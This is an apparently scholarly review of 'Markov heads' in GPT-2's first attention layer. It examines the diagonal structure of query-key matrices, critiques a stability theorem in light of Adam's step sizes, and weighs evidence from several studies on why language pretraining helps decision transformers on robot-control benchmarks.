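Softmax complicates this slightly, because a token can gain attention only if others lose it. The update therefore also subtracts outer products between different tokens. If the tokens are independent and training favours self-attention equally for all of them, the average update is a multiple of the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The diagonal of that matrix contains the variances of the coordinates, which can't be negative. If training discourages self-attention, the sign flips, making the diagonal negative, as in GPT-2's early previous-token heads.

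This explanation doesn't depend on next-token prediction. Any task that rewards attention to the current token, or to tokens like it, pushes the diagonal up. That fits the visible diagonals in BERT, which learned to fill in masked words, and in vision transformers, which learned to classify photographs. It also suggests different causes for the two conditions of the diagonal test. The sign would reflect whether training rewarded matching, and the ratio would depend partly on how strongly the model's coordinates are correlated. CLIP's all-positive diagonals and low ratios are compatible with this, but nobody has tested it. The calculation also assumes that A can be any matrix, but a head in GPT-2 or CLIP can only represent one of rank 64 or less.

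Next-token prediction might still raise the ratio through the few unusually large columns that Saponati and colleagues found in models trained this way. But their theory of how these columns arise should also apply to GPT-J, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 differs.

### How much of the structure comes from the starting weights?

In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained 36 small GPT-style models to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The query and key weights started out identical in some models, as independent random matrices in others, and as matrices with no overlap in the rest. The table shows how closely the two sets of weights were aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical directions.

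| Starting weights | Alignment at the start | Alignment after 45 epochs | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.191 |
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.197 |
| No overlap | near 0 | 0.20 | 1.197 |

Training partly aligned weights that started out unrelated, and it did not erase alignment that was there from the start. The differences in loss were not statistically significant, so strong alignment seems to have little effect on how well these models predict text.

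Alignment is closely related to the diagonal of A, because the dot products between matching columns of W_Q and W_K add up to the trace of A. But the measure appears to ignore signs, since its starting value for independent weights, 0.0498, is almost exactly the average absolute cosine between random vectors of 256 numbers, the width of these models. An alignment of 0.19 could therefore mean a positive diagonal in some heads and a negative one in others, which is what Trockman and Kolter saw in GPT-2. GPT-2's query and key weights started out random and independent, so its strong diagonals must have developed during training.

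Gupta and colleagues also found that attention can sharpen in a way that has little to do with the diagonal. During training, queries spread over more dimensions while keys tended to concentrate in fewer. Attention became sharper when the researchers forced the keys to concentrate and softer when they kept the keys' original spread. Averaged over random seeds, the difference between queries and keys widened in all the small models, but it did not widen in all the larger public ones.

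### Does a positive diagonal help?

Training might favour a positive diagonal because it is useful. Trockman and Kolter tested this by building the diagonal into models before training, a method they call mimetic initialization. They set each query-key matrix close to a positive multiple of the identity and each output-value matrix close to a negative multiple. A small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, rose from 86.07% to 90.78%. On ImageNet, the gain was 4.1 percentage points with one training recipe and about 0.5 with a longer one.

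Their tests of the separate parts show how much the query-key diagonal contributes:

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither diagonal | 87.39% |
| Query-key diagonal only | 89.17% |
| Output-value diagonal only | 87.23% |
| Both diagonals | 91.38% |
| Attention weights and positions from a pretrained model | 91.15% |

The query-key diagonal helped by itself and helped more in combination. With both, the simple formula did slightly better than attention weights copied from a model trained on ImageNet. Part of the benefit of pretraining in vision may therefore come from a good starting structure rather than specific knowledge of images.

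The gains for language were small. The same method reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.87 to 28.21 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Trockman and Kolter didn't separate the two diagonals in this experiment.

A query-key diagonal makes repeated symbols easy to detect. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tasks such as telling "AA" and "BB" apart from "AB" and "BC", then tested models on symbols that weren't in the training data. If each symbol has its own coordinate, the table of dot products between tokens, XXᵀ, has four ones for "AA" and two for "AB". "CC" has the same table as "AA", and "CD" the same as "AB", even if C and D never appeared in training. A model that uses this table can therefore apply what it has learned to new symbols.

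Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave heads easier access to the table by adding aI to the query-key product, where I is the identity matrix and a is a trainable number. On several such tasks, the change reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch with this term and a similar one in the output-value matrix, which together added 288 parameters. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on the small WikiText-2 dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on WikiText-103.

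This is a more specific reason for a diagonal than the need to attend to the current token, and it fits the evidence that L0H1 and L0H5 detect duplicates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues noticed that some heads in pretrained GPT-2 have strong diagonals. They suggested these might explain why it learned one of their tasks faster than a randomly initialized model, but did not test this by removing the diagonals. The added term, aI, is also more powerful than an ordinary diagonal because it has full rank and can match tokens in all 768 dimensions, while a GPT-2 head is limited to 64.

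### What changed during fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-DT for 100,000 steps and recalculated the ratios. They did the same for a decision transformer built from CLIP. The table includes the three Markov heads and some of the others.

| Head | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change | All-positive diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 L0H1 | 23.61 | 24.17 | +2% | before and after |
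| GPT-2 L0H5 | 29.67 | 29.45 | −1% | before and after |
| GPT-2 L0H10 | 23.70 | 23.44 | −1% | before and after |
| GPT-2 L0H3 | 7.63 | 7.15 | −6% | only before |
| GPT-2 L0H4 | 6.54 | 5.78 | −12% | only before |
| GPT-2 L0H9 | 15.37 | 14.16 | −8% | neither |
| CLIP head 5 | 2.25 | 3.13 | +39% | only before |
| CLIP head 6 | 2.99 | 1.32 | −56% | only before |
| CLIP head 7 | 7.49 | 3.68 | −51% | neither |

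The Markov heads changed the least in their layer, while each of the other nine heads changed by at least 3.8%. Two of those, L0H3 and L0H4, lost their all-positive diagonals, although they are among GPT-2's strongest current-token heads on text. All five CLIP heads with an all-positive diagonal also lost it. Fine-tuning on these tasks can therefore change a query-key matrix's diagonal considerably, which makes the Markov heads' stability more notable.

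In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same kind of control tasks, also for 100,000 steps. Overall, the model's weights also stayed close to their pretrained values, although those in the early layers, where the Markov heads are, changed relatively more. The model's internal activations changed a great deal, so stable weights do not imply that the model processes its inputs in the same way. Takagi compared whole sets of parameters, and GPT-2 stores the weights of all the heads in a layer together, so his results can't be broken down by head.

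### What Theorem 4.5 proves

Theorem 4.5 gives a number of training steps during which a Markov matrix is certain to remain one. Let D be the matrix's average diagonal entry and O the average absolute value of the others. At the start, D is at least (r + ρ)O, so ρ is the margin by which the head passes the test. Suppose the learning rate never exceeds η and no gradient has a norm above B. The matrix is still a Markov matrix after N steps if

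NηB < ρO/(r + 1) and NηB < A_aa for every a.

The proof assumes that each step changes A by the learning rate times the gradient, so no entry can move by more than ηB in one step or m = NηB in N steps. The second condition requires m to be smaller than the smallest initial diagonal entry, which keeps every diagonal entry positive.

For the ratio, the worst case is that every diagonal entry falls by m and every other entry grows by m in absolute value. The ratio is then (D − m)/(O + m), which exceeds r if

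D − rO > (r + 1)m.

The left side is at least ρO, so the inequality holds whenever m < ρO/(r + 1), which is the first condition. The proof is correct if its assumption about the steps holds.

Zhao and colleagues give a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, gradients on the order of 10⁻⁶ and an average off-diagonal entry on the order of 10⁻². With these figures, no entry can move by more than 10⁻¹⁰ per step. L0H1 has a margin of 15.61 at r = 8, so its average entries can move by 0.017 before the ratio is at risk. That would take about 170 million steps. At r = 20, the margin is only 3.61 and the guarantee lasts 17 million steps. Both are far more than the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. (The condition on the smallest diagonal entry could shorten the guarantee, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that entry's size.)

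### Adam takes much larger steps

The measured ratios contradict these figures. If entries moved by at most 10⁻¹⁰ per step, 100,000 steps could move them by at most 0.00001. With an average off-diagonal entry of 0.01, L0H1's ratio could rise from 23.61 to no more than 23.64. It rose to 24.17, so the entries must have moved, on average, at least 20 times as far as the supposed maximum.

The likely reason is Adam, the training algorithm that Zhao and colleagues mention in their proof. Adam doesn't multiply the gradient by the learning rate alone. For each weight, it also divides by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient:

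step = η × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶, the fraction is about 0.99 and the step is almost the full learning rate, 10⁻⁴. A gradient a hundred times as large would produce nearly the same step. Describing this as a learning rate times a gradient of 10⁻⁶ would require an effective learning rate of about 100, not 10⁻⁴.

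Adam applies these steps to W_Q and W_K, so how far each step moves A depends on the size of those weights. Random weights of about 0.04 would produce off-diagonal entries of about 0.01 in A. Changing each weight by 10⁻⁴ would then move an entry of A by about 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the changes had random signs, and by about 4 × 10⁻⁴ if they all pushed the entry in the same direction. A rough estimate of 10⁻⁴ per step is reasonable because it lies between these two values.

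The steps could be smaller if 10⁻⁶ is the norm of the whole gradient matrix, because a typical entry would then be only about 10⁻⁹. ε would dominate the denominator and reduce the step to roughly a tenth of the learning rate. The table shows how long the guarantee on L0H1's ratio lasts in each case.

| Largest movement per step | Steps guaranteed at r = 20 | Steps guaranteed at r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
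| 10⁻¹⁰ (learning rate times gradient) | 17 million | 170 million |
| 10⁻⁵ (Adam with very small gradients) | 170 | 1,700 |
| 10⁻⁴ (Adam with full steps) | 17 | 170 |

Zhao and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. With full Adam steps, this warmup extends the guarantee at r = 8 from 170 steps to about 1,900, still less than 2% of the fine-tuning run. Theorem 4.5 therefore does not explain why the ratios were stable.

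Something else must have kept the weights from moving steadily in one direction. Takagi found that gradients from different training examples conflicted more in pretrained models than in randomly initialized ones. When gradients conflict, their average shrinks but their average square does not, so Adam takes smaller steps, and successive steps tend to cancel.

The attention pattern may also limit how much fine-tuning changes Markov heads. When a head puts nearly all its weight on the current token, a small change in its scores barely affects its output, so the gradient for its query and key weights is small. Trockman and Kolter, citing earlier work, note that a head with a perfectly diagonal pattern passes no gradient to these weights. Adam normally compensates for small gradients, but not when they are well below its constant ε. This could explain why the three Markov heads changed less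 than their neighbours, if they do attend mostly to the current token in GPT2-DT.

### Can fine-tuning change the attention?

*Unveiling Markov heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* claims in its abstract to prove that the extreme attention "cannot be changed by re-training embedding layer or fine-tuning". Theorem 4.5 is weaker, because it covers a limited number of steps and concerns the query-key matrix, not the attention pattern. If fine-tuning made that matrix a hundred times smaller, the diagonal ratio would stay the same but attention would become much more even.

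Retraining the embedding layer alone could also remove the focus on the current token. W_K turns 768 numbers into 64, so it maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. If the new embedding layer placed every token vector in those directions, all tokens would have the same key. The scores in each row would then be equal, and at the sixtieth token the current token would get 1/60 of the attention. Layer normalization removes at most one of these directions, which leaves more than enough for the inputs, since a state in Hopper, one of the simulated robot tasks, has only 11 numbers.

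This shows that the change is possible but doesn't show that training would make it. Zhao and colleagues' heatmaps show a Markov head that still attends mainly to the current state after fine-tuning. They cover only one head under one set of training conditions, and a longer run, a higher learning rate, or a task that penalizes attention to the current state could change the result.

Reversing the sign of the key weights and biases in L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 before fine-tuning would help explain why their positive diagonals persist. This turns A into −A, which makes every diagonal entry negative without changing the size of any weight. If the diagonals became positive again, that would mean training on the control tasks favors positive diagonals. If they stayed negative and the model performed just as well, the original diagonals probably persisted because fine-tuning put little pressure on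 them to change.

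## Do these heads explain why language pretraining helps in control tasks?

Markov heads may account for part of the gain on some simulated robots, but they are unlikely to be the main reason pretraining helps. Zhao and colleagues found that a model based on GPT-2 did worse on several robot tasks when it was trained with a penalty on the use of these heads. But GPT-2's weights can also help when the model receives no past states for the heads to ignore. In one large comparison, pretraining on random tokens also gave a bigger average gain than pretraining on Wikipedia.

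### Learning control from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most agents learn by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that uses only previously collected data, so the agent can't try an action to see what happens.

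*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this problem into sequence prediction. It represents each episode as a repeating series of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. If the rewards in a three-step episode are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2.

A separate linear layer converts each kind of item into a vector. The model then adds the same learned time-step vector to all three items in a step. The context covers K time steps, usually 20 in the robot tasks, so the transformer receives up to 3K tokens. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. When the model controls the robot, the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In the example, the target falls from 3 to 2 after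 the first step. The aim is for the model to produce actions like those that led to the requested return in the data.

Most of the results below come from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded episodes. Its main robots are Hopper, which has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have two. The "medium" data come from a controller that scores about a third as high as an expert. The "medium-replay" data come from an agent's training up to that level, and the "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert episodes. On the benchmark's scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

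### The puzzle of GPT-2's weights

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, initialized decision transformers with weights from models that had never processed robot data. They fine-tuned each on nine D4RL datasets and compared the results with Chen and colleagues' scores for a model trained from scratch.

| Starting weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (web text) | 80.1 |
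| ChibiT (Wikipedia) | 78.3 |
| CLIP text encoder (captions) | 76.3 |
| Random | 74.7 |
| ImageGPT (pixels) | 3.7 |

ChibiT, a tiny language model with three layers of one head each, scored only 1.8 points lower than GPT-2, which has 144 times as many parameters. Pretraining also saved time. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, ChibiT came close to its best score in 43 minutes, while a decision transformer trained from scratch took more than three hours.

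*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced LaMo, a refined method that freezes GPT-2's original weights and trains small additions to the attention weights. These additions make up 0.7% of the parameters. LaMo also replaces the linear input and output layers with small nonlinear networks, and it can continue training on text alongside the control task. It helped most when data were scarce. With 0.5% to 10% of the robot data, its average score was 57.4, compared with 39.4 for a decision transformer trained from scratch. With all the data, the averages were 63.3 and 57.9.

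Neither study traced the benefit to particular heads. Zhao and colleagues proposed that the benefit comes from the three Markov heads in GPT-2's first layer, because these heads make the model focus on the current state.

### How much memory do the tasks need?

This explanation depends on some tasks needing much less memory than others. A walking robot's state includes its posture and how fast its joints are moving, so a good controller can choose its next action from the current state alone. In practice, longer histories add little. When Reid and colleagues increased the context from 20 to 60 time steps, ChibiT's average on the medium data went from 67.7 to 67.3.

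In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence that recent information is enough. On Hopper-medium, an ordinary decision transformer spread its attention over all 20 time steps. They replaced the query-key calculation with a table of trainable attention weights that stayed the same for every input. After training, most of the weight lay in a narrow band near the diagonal, and the model scored much better.

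Kim and colleagues built a new model, Decision ConvFormer, around this result. It replaces attention with fixed filters that combine each token with the five before it, which covers the current and previous time steps. At the current state, the filter therefore also includes the return-to-go and the previous state. This supports a preference for recent tokens, but not for the current token alone. An ordinary decision transformer did worse when Kim and colleagues shortened its context, so removing old states was not enough to produce the benefit.

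Mazes are supposed to be the opposite case. In PointMaze, the model steers a ball to a goal and receives the positions of both, but not those of the walls. Zhao and colleagues argue that it must therefore work out the layout from the ball's path so far, which requires a long memory.

That argument is weaker if the walls stay in the same place, as they do in D4RL's mazes, because the network can learn the layout from the training data and store it in its weights. It may still need the previous position to estimate the ball's speed, but that is only one step back. A longer history could still help the model predict the recorded actions if the controller that produced them was following a plan.

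Kim and colleagues also tested AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Decision ConvFormer did 24% better than the decision transformer there. Stacking layers lets its filters reach further back, but three layers still cover only 15 earlier tokens, or five time steps. A model that favours recent information can do well in a maze, so poor results in mazes do not by themselves show that a model needed more memory.

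### Which heads affect the chosen action?

Zhao and colleagues' GPT2-DT, a decision transformer that starts with GPT-2's weights, scored 77.9 on Hopper-medium, compared with 67.4 for a model trained from scratch. In the large PointMaze, GPT2-DT took longer to reach the goal, at 257.3 steps compared with 195.3 for the model trained from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-DT and then tested how much each first-layer head mattered. They recorded the actions the model chose, set one head's output to zero, and measured how far the action moved. An action in Hopper has three numbers. For example, if removing a head changed the action from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.5), the head's importance score would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

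The Markov heads had high importance scores in both locomotion and PointMaze, but the score doesn't show whether zeroing a head made the action better or worse. Zhao and colleagues think the same heads help in locomotion and cause harm in mazes, so by their account a head can score high whether it helps or harms. As with any zeroing test, the score also can't separate the effect of the head's attention from the effect of its linear map.

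### GPT2-DTMA and the penalty experiment

Zhao and colleagues next built GPT2-DTMA, which can adjust how much it uses each head. A small gate reads the current token's vector e and applies a linear layer and softmax. This gives 12 weights g_i that add up to 1, and the model multiplies each head's output H_i by its weight:

y = Σ_i g_i(e) H_i(e).

On Hopper-medium, the three Markov heads had a combined gate weight of 0.488, compared with the 0.25 (3/12) they would have if the gate treated all heads equally. The average Markov head had a weight of 0.163, nearly three times the average of 0.057 for the other nine heads.

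They then trained another version with a penalty for using the Markov heads:

loss = action error + 0.1 × (g_1 + g_5 + g_10).

The penalty cut the combined weight from 0.488 to 0.184, and the Hopper-medium score fell from 77.4 to 70.8. The table gives the scores on all nine locomotion datasets and their averages.

| Dataset | From scratch | GPT2-DT | GPT2-DTMA | GPT2-DTMA with penalty | CLIP weights |
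|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 67.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 74.1 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 108.6 | 111.7 | 111.6 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d-medium | 74.3 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 71.9 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 107.6 | 108.1 | 108.6 | 108.2 | 107.9 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.8 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
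| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 39.2 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

Without the penalty, GPT2-DTMA averages 3.7 points more than the model trained from scratch, but with the penalty it averages only 0.5 more. Adding a gate to a randomly initialized decision transformer left the average almost unchanged, at 75.1, so the gate alone does not explain the advantage. These results are the strongest evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

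Two other sets of starting weights, from CLIP and GPT-J, had no Markov heads. On Hopper-medium, the model initialized from CLIP scored 66.9, slightly below the model trained from scratch, and the one initialized from GPT-J scored 71.6.

### The gate in mazes

In mazes, the gate recovered most of the performance lost by using GPT-2's weights. The table shows the average number of steps to reach the goal, so lower is better.

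| Maze | From scratch | From scratch, with gate | GPT2-DT | GPT2-DTMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 56.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| PointMaze, medium | 158.7 | 155.0 | 188.0 | 146.3 |
| PointMaze, large | 195.3 | 217.0 | 257.3 | 203.0 |
| AntMaze, small | 113 | 135 | 154 | 128 |
| AntMaze, medium | 389 | 433 | over 500 | 407 |

In the large PointMaze, the gate closed 88% of the gap between GPT2-DT and the model trained from scratch. The same gate made the randomly initialized model worse there, so it seems to help by correcting something specific to GPT-2's weights.

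Another experiment suggests that the problem lies in attention. Zhao and colleagues trained only GPT2-DT's embedding and feed-forward layers and left its attention weights unchanged. It then took 286 steps in the large maze, compared with 257 when all the weights could change. But this version also had fewer trainable parameters, which could have hurt its performance too.

If the Markov heads are the reason language pretraining helps, the gate should use them less in mazes than in locomotion. Zhao and colleagues tested this with different amounts of context.

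| Time steps of context | Markov heads' weight, large PointMaze | Steps to goal | Markov heads' weight, Hopper-medium | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.397 | 236.3 | 0.505 | 77.1 |
| 20 | 0.310 | 230.7 | 0.488 | 77.4 |
| 30 | 0.234 | 226.0 | 0.480 | 76.3 |
| 40 | 0.188 | 214.3 | 0.461 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 203.0 | 0.440 | 75.8 |

In Hopper, the Markov heads' weight stays well above the even share of 0.25. In the maze, it starts above that level and falls below it once the context reaches 30 steps. The difference between the two tasks fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that using the Markov heads less shortened the path. The model also had more history, which could have improved its actions and separately changed the gate. Keeping the context at 50 steps while forcing the Markov heads' weight back up to 0.397 would separate these effects.

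A head's contribution depends on the length of its output vector as well as its gate weight, so a gate weight alone, like an attention weight, doesn't measure contribution. Comparing the lengths of the weighted outputs would show how much each head contributes in the two tasks.

### How strong is the evidence?

Zhao and colleagues ran each model with three random seeds. If their published ranges are standard deviations across seeds, GPT2-DT's lead on Hopper-medium is about nine standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, its lead is only about one standard error. All the HalfCheetah differences are within the variation between seeds. Hopper-medium accounts for 10.5 of the 23.6 points that GPT2-DT gains across the nine datasets, so any general claim about locomotion depends heavily on one dataset from one robot.

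The penalty experiment needs a control that penalizes three other heads. GPT2-DTMA had learned to rely on the Markov heads more than on the rest, and penalizing the heads a model relies on most could make it worse whatever those heads do. Three average non-Markov heads have a combined weight of only 0.17, so it cannot fall by 0.304, as the Markov heads' weight did. A fair control would instead reduce both groups' weights by the same proportion, which means cutting the other group's to about 0.06.

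Tests should include L0H3 and L0H4, which attend strongly to the current token in text but don't meet the definition of a Markov head. If the benefit comes from attention to the current state, penalizing these two heads should also lower the score, provided they still attend that way in a decision transformer. If the score drops only when the Markov heads are penalized, the cause could be something else those heads share, such as their linear maps.

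The CLIP and GPT-J results are harder to interpret because these models differ from GPT-2 in many other ways. On Hopper-medium, GPT-J also gained 4.2 points over the model trained from scratch, about two fifths of GPT-2's gain, so some of the benefit does not require Markov heads. The penalized version of GPT2-DTMA kept a gain of 3.4 points, but it still used its Markov heads to some extent.

The difference between GPT2-DT and the model trained from scratch may also come from model design, because Zhao and colleagues built on LaMo, which changes more than the starting weights. Takagi made a cleaner comparison by giving a randomly initialized model the same architecture as GPT-2. On Hopper-medium, the randomly initialized model scored 67.7 and the pretrained model scored 79.5, so the weights made the difference there. But they made almost no difference to the final scores on Walker2d-medium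 (71.0 random, 71.2 pretrained) or HalfCheetah-medium (48.6 random, 48.4 pretrained).

### The Hopper-medium result varies between studies

Because so much of the evidence comes from Hopper-medium, it matters whether other researchers find the same gain.

| Study | Seeds | From scratch | Language pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | 3 | 67.6 | 79.1 (GPT-2), 82.1 (ChibiT) |
| Takagi | 1 | 67.7 | 79.5 (GPT-2) |
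| *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* | 3 | 60.9 | 74.1 (LaMo) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | 67.4 | 77.9 (GPT2-DT) |
| *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) | 20 | 58.2 | 58.4 (Wikipedia) |

Four of the studies found a gain of more than ten points. The study with by far the most seeds found none.

How researchers choose which result to report could explain part of the difference. Reid and colleagues stopped training early based on the model's performance in the simulator. This tends to favour models whose scores fluctuate, because they have more high points to choose from. The 20-seed study instead averaged the last four evaluations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the LaMo experiments also averaged over the end of training and still found a gain. Zhao and colleagues tested their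 models every 500 steps but don't make clear which tests produced the published scores.

The 20-seed study shows that language pretraining doesn't reliably produce the gain that the Markov heads are supposed to explain. It used a small model like ChibiT, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's weights are useless on Hopper-medium. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' comparison with 20 seeds would be useful before attributing the gain to particular heads.

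### GPT-2 helps even when there is no past

Takagi tested a decision transformer that receives only one time step. When it chooses an action, its input is two tokens, the return-to-go and the current state, with no earlier states or actions.

| Dataset | Random weights, one time step | GPT-2 weights, one time step |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | −0.24 | 83.73 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 49.0 | 47.7 |
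| Walker2d-medium | 69.1 | 69.0 |

The Hopper result is a serious problem for the idea that Markov heads help by making the model ignore the past. The model had no past to ignore, yet it failed completely without GPT-2's weights and became a good controller with them. The heads could still have helped in other ways, such as by applying a useful linear map to the current state or by keeping the return-to-go from mixing with it, but neither is the explanation that Zhao and colleagues gave.

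Takagi argues that language pretraining gives the model "context-like information", which can stand in for the missing time steps. He does not define this information precisely, and the results can be explained without it. The state already contains what a controller needs, and without any history, random initial weights did as well as GPT-2's on the other two robots. A simpler explanation is that the randomly initialized model failed to learn an available solution on Hopper, and that GPT-2's weights made training easier. Takagi used only one seed, so the failure might not happen every time.

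He also took a randomly initialized model and replaced one of its 12 layers with the corresponding layer from GPT-2. He then trained it on Hopper with a single time step. Every pretrained layer except layer 1 sped up early learning. (The numbering starts at 0, so the three Markov heads are in the first layer, not in layer 1.)

Useful weights are therefore spread throughout GPT-2, not confined to the layer with the three Markov heads. Layer 1 is a surprising exception because it contains L1H11, which has the third-highest current-token score in GPT-2 on random text. If attention to the current token were the main benefit, layer 1 should have been one of the more helpful layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because L1H11 may behave differently when the layer before it has random weights. Measuring the attention of each transplanted layer would show whether it kept its usual pattern.

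As further evidence for his explanation, Takagi measured how far back each layer attends on average. Early in training with one time step, this distance barely changed in most of GPT-2's layers but changed much more in a randomly initialized model. He concluded that GPT-2 preserves a useful way of handling context. But with so few tokens, attention can't reach far in either model, and a stable distance doesn't show that the attention pattern is useful.

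### Is sequence modelling the common factor?

The LaMo paper attributes the benefit of language pretraining to GPT-2's ability to model sequences. Language and robot episodes both unfold in order, so a model that has learned to use order in one might have an advantage in the other. The paper tests this by changing what the model learns before it sees any control data.

One test used two models with GPT-2's architecture, one trained on Wikipedia text for 100,000 steps and the other on Wikipedia text with its words randomly shuffled. Both were competitive with a decision transformer trained from scratch, and the success of the shuffled-text model suggests that grammar and meaning are not essential. Both did worse than the original GPT-2 on some tasks, but GPT-2 had also trained on much more varied text, so its advantage can't be attributed to word order alone. Comparing the two Wikipedia models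 is more informative, but the paper uses both mainly to show that GPT-2 is better.

Another test replaced GPT-2 with ImageGPT, a transformer of the same general type that predicts images pixel by pixel. On six datasets from Atari video games, LaMo averaged 165.6 with GPT-2 and 113.6 with ImageGPT, while the decision transformer trained from scratch averaged 117.7. The paper attributes the difference to language models being better at modelling sequence structure. After their own tests of ImageGPT, Reid and colleagues had earlier suggested that the reason might be that language has a natural order, whereas an image has to be unrolled into a sequence.

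ImageGPT is also a difficult case for the Markov-head explanation. Reid and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on Hopper, its early layers had a "notably stronger recency bias" than GPT-2's. Yet it scored only 5.7 on Hopper-medium, so a preference for recent tokens is not enough to make starting weights useful.

The failure may have had little to do with attention, though. Takagi found that ImageGPT's gradients were so large that gradient clipping kept shrinking them, and that the first normalization layer accounted for most of their size. This could have prevented the rest of the model from learning. LaMo freezes most of the pretrained weights, and its ImageGPT version did not collapse in the same way on most of the Atari datasets. The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but they suggest that the training method can matter as much as what the model learned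 in pretraining.

"Sequence modelling" is also too broad to be a direct alternative to an explanation based on particular heads, because attending to the current token could be part of it. To test the sequence-modelling explanation, researchers would need to name a more specific ability, such as detecting repeated tokens, and show that models with more of that ability gain more on control tasks.

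### Pretraining on random tokens

The strongest challenge to both explanations comes from *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its experiments replaced text with sequences from a Markov chain, a simple random process that moved between 100 states, each of which became a token. The transition probabilities were random and unrelated to robots. A small transformer learned to predict the next token for 20,000 training steps, a quarter of the number used for Wikipedia, before fine-tuning on the control data.

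One version drew each token independently with equal probability, which removed even the connection between neighbouring tokens. The best possible prediction is then always 1% for every token, and attending to the current token cannot improve it.

The table shows averages over 12 datasets with 20 seeds each. The temperature controls how much more likely some of the chain's transitions are than others. The middle column estimates how much the current token reduces uncertainty about the next one. This estimate assumes that the random values used to compute the transition probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

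| Pretraining data | Reduction in uncertainty from the current token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | — | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | none | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, temperature 1 | under 1% | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, temperature 0.1 | about 28% | 73.1 |
| Markov chain, temperature 0.01 | most of it | 71.7 |

Pretraining on independent random tokens raised the average by 3.6 points, more than pretraining on Wikipedia did. Because the tokens are independent, this gain can't come from learning that the current token predicts the next one, or from learning to use longer sequences.

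The Markov chain with a temperature of 1 added another 2.3 points. This result best fits Zhao and colleagues' idea, because the current token in such a chain is the only one that matters for predicting the next. But the connection between consecutive tokens is extremely weak at this temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the current token is far more informative, yet the control score is slightly lower. At 0.01, the score drops to about the level reached with independent tokens. If learning to focus on the current token caused the improvement, we would expect a stronger connection to help more.

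However, the residual connection already carries the current token forward, so training on a Markov chain might lead the heads to contribute very little instead of attending to that token. Measuring their attention patterns and the sizes of their output vectors before fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities. Each model has only three heads, so examining all of them would be easy.

Longer dependencies did not help either. The average fell from 73.6 to 71.8 when each token depended on the previous five tokens instead of only the last. This is evidence against the idea that text helps because of its long-range structure. It is also compatible with a preference for local information, although independent tokens, which have no local structure, did nearly as well as the five-step chain.

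A similar experiment used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that estimates the long-term value of each action using networks without attention heads. Before training CQL on the robot data, the researchers trained its network to predict the next state in a random artificial process. CQL's average score over the same 12 datasets rose from 78.0 to 84.9. When the pretraining states were random and independent of each other, it reached 83.7. These gains are about as large as those for the decision transformer.

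Pretraining on unrelated data can therefore help even a network without attention heads. The paper suggests that it may make later training smoother, which would also fit Takagi's result on Hopper with a single time step. The paper doesn't identify which property of the weights is responsible. Differences in the scale of the weights could be enough, since partly trained weights may produce better-behaved gradients than newly initialized ones.

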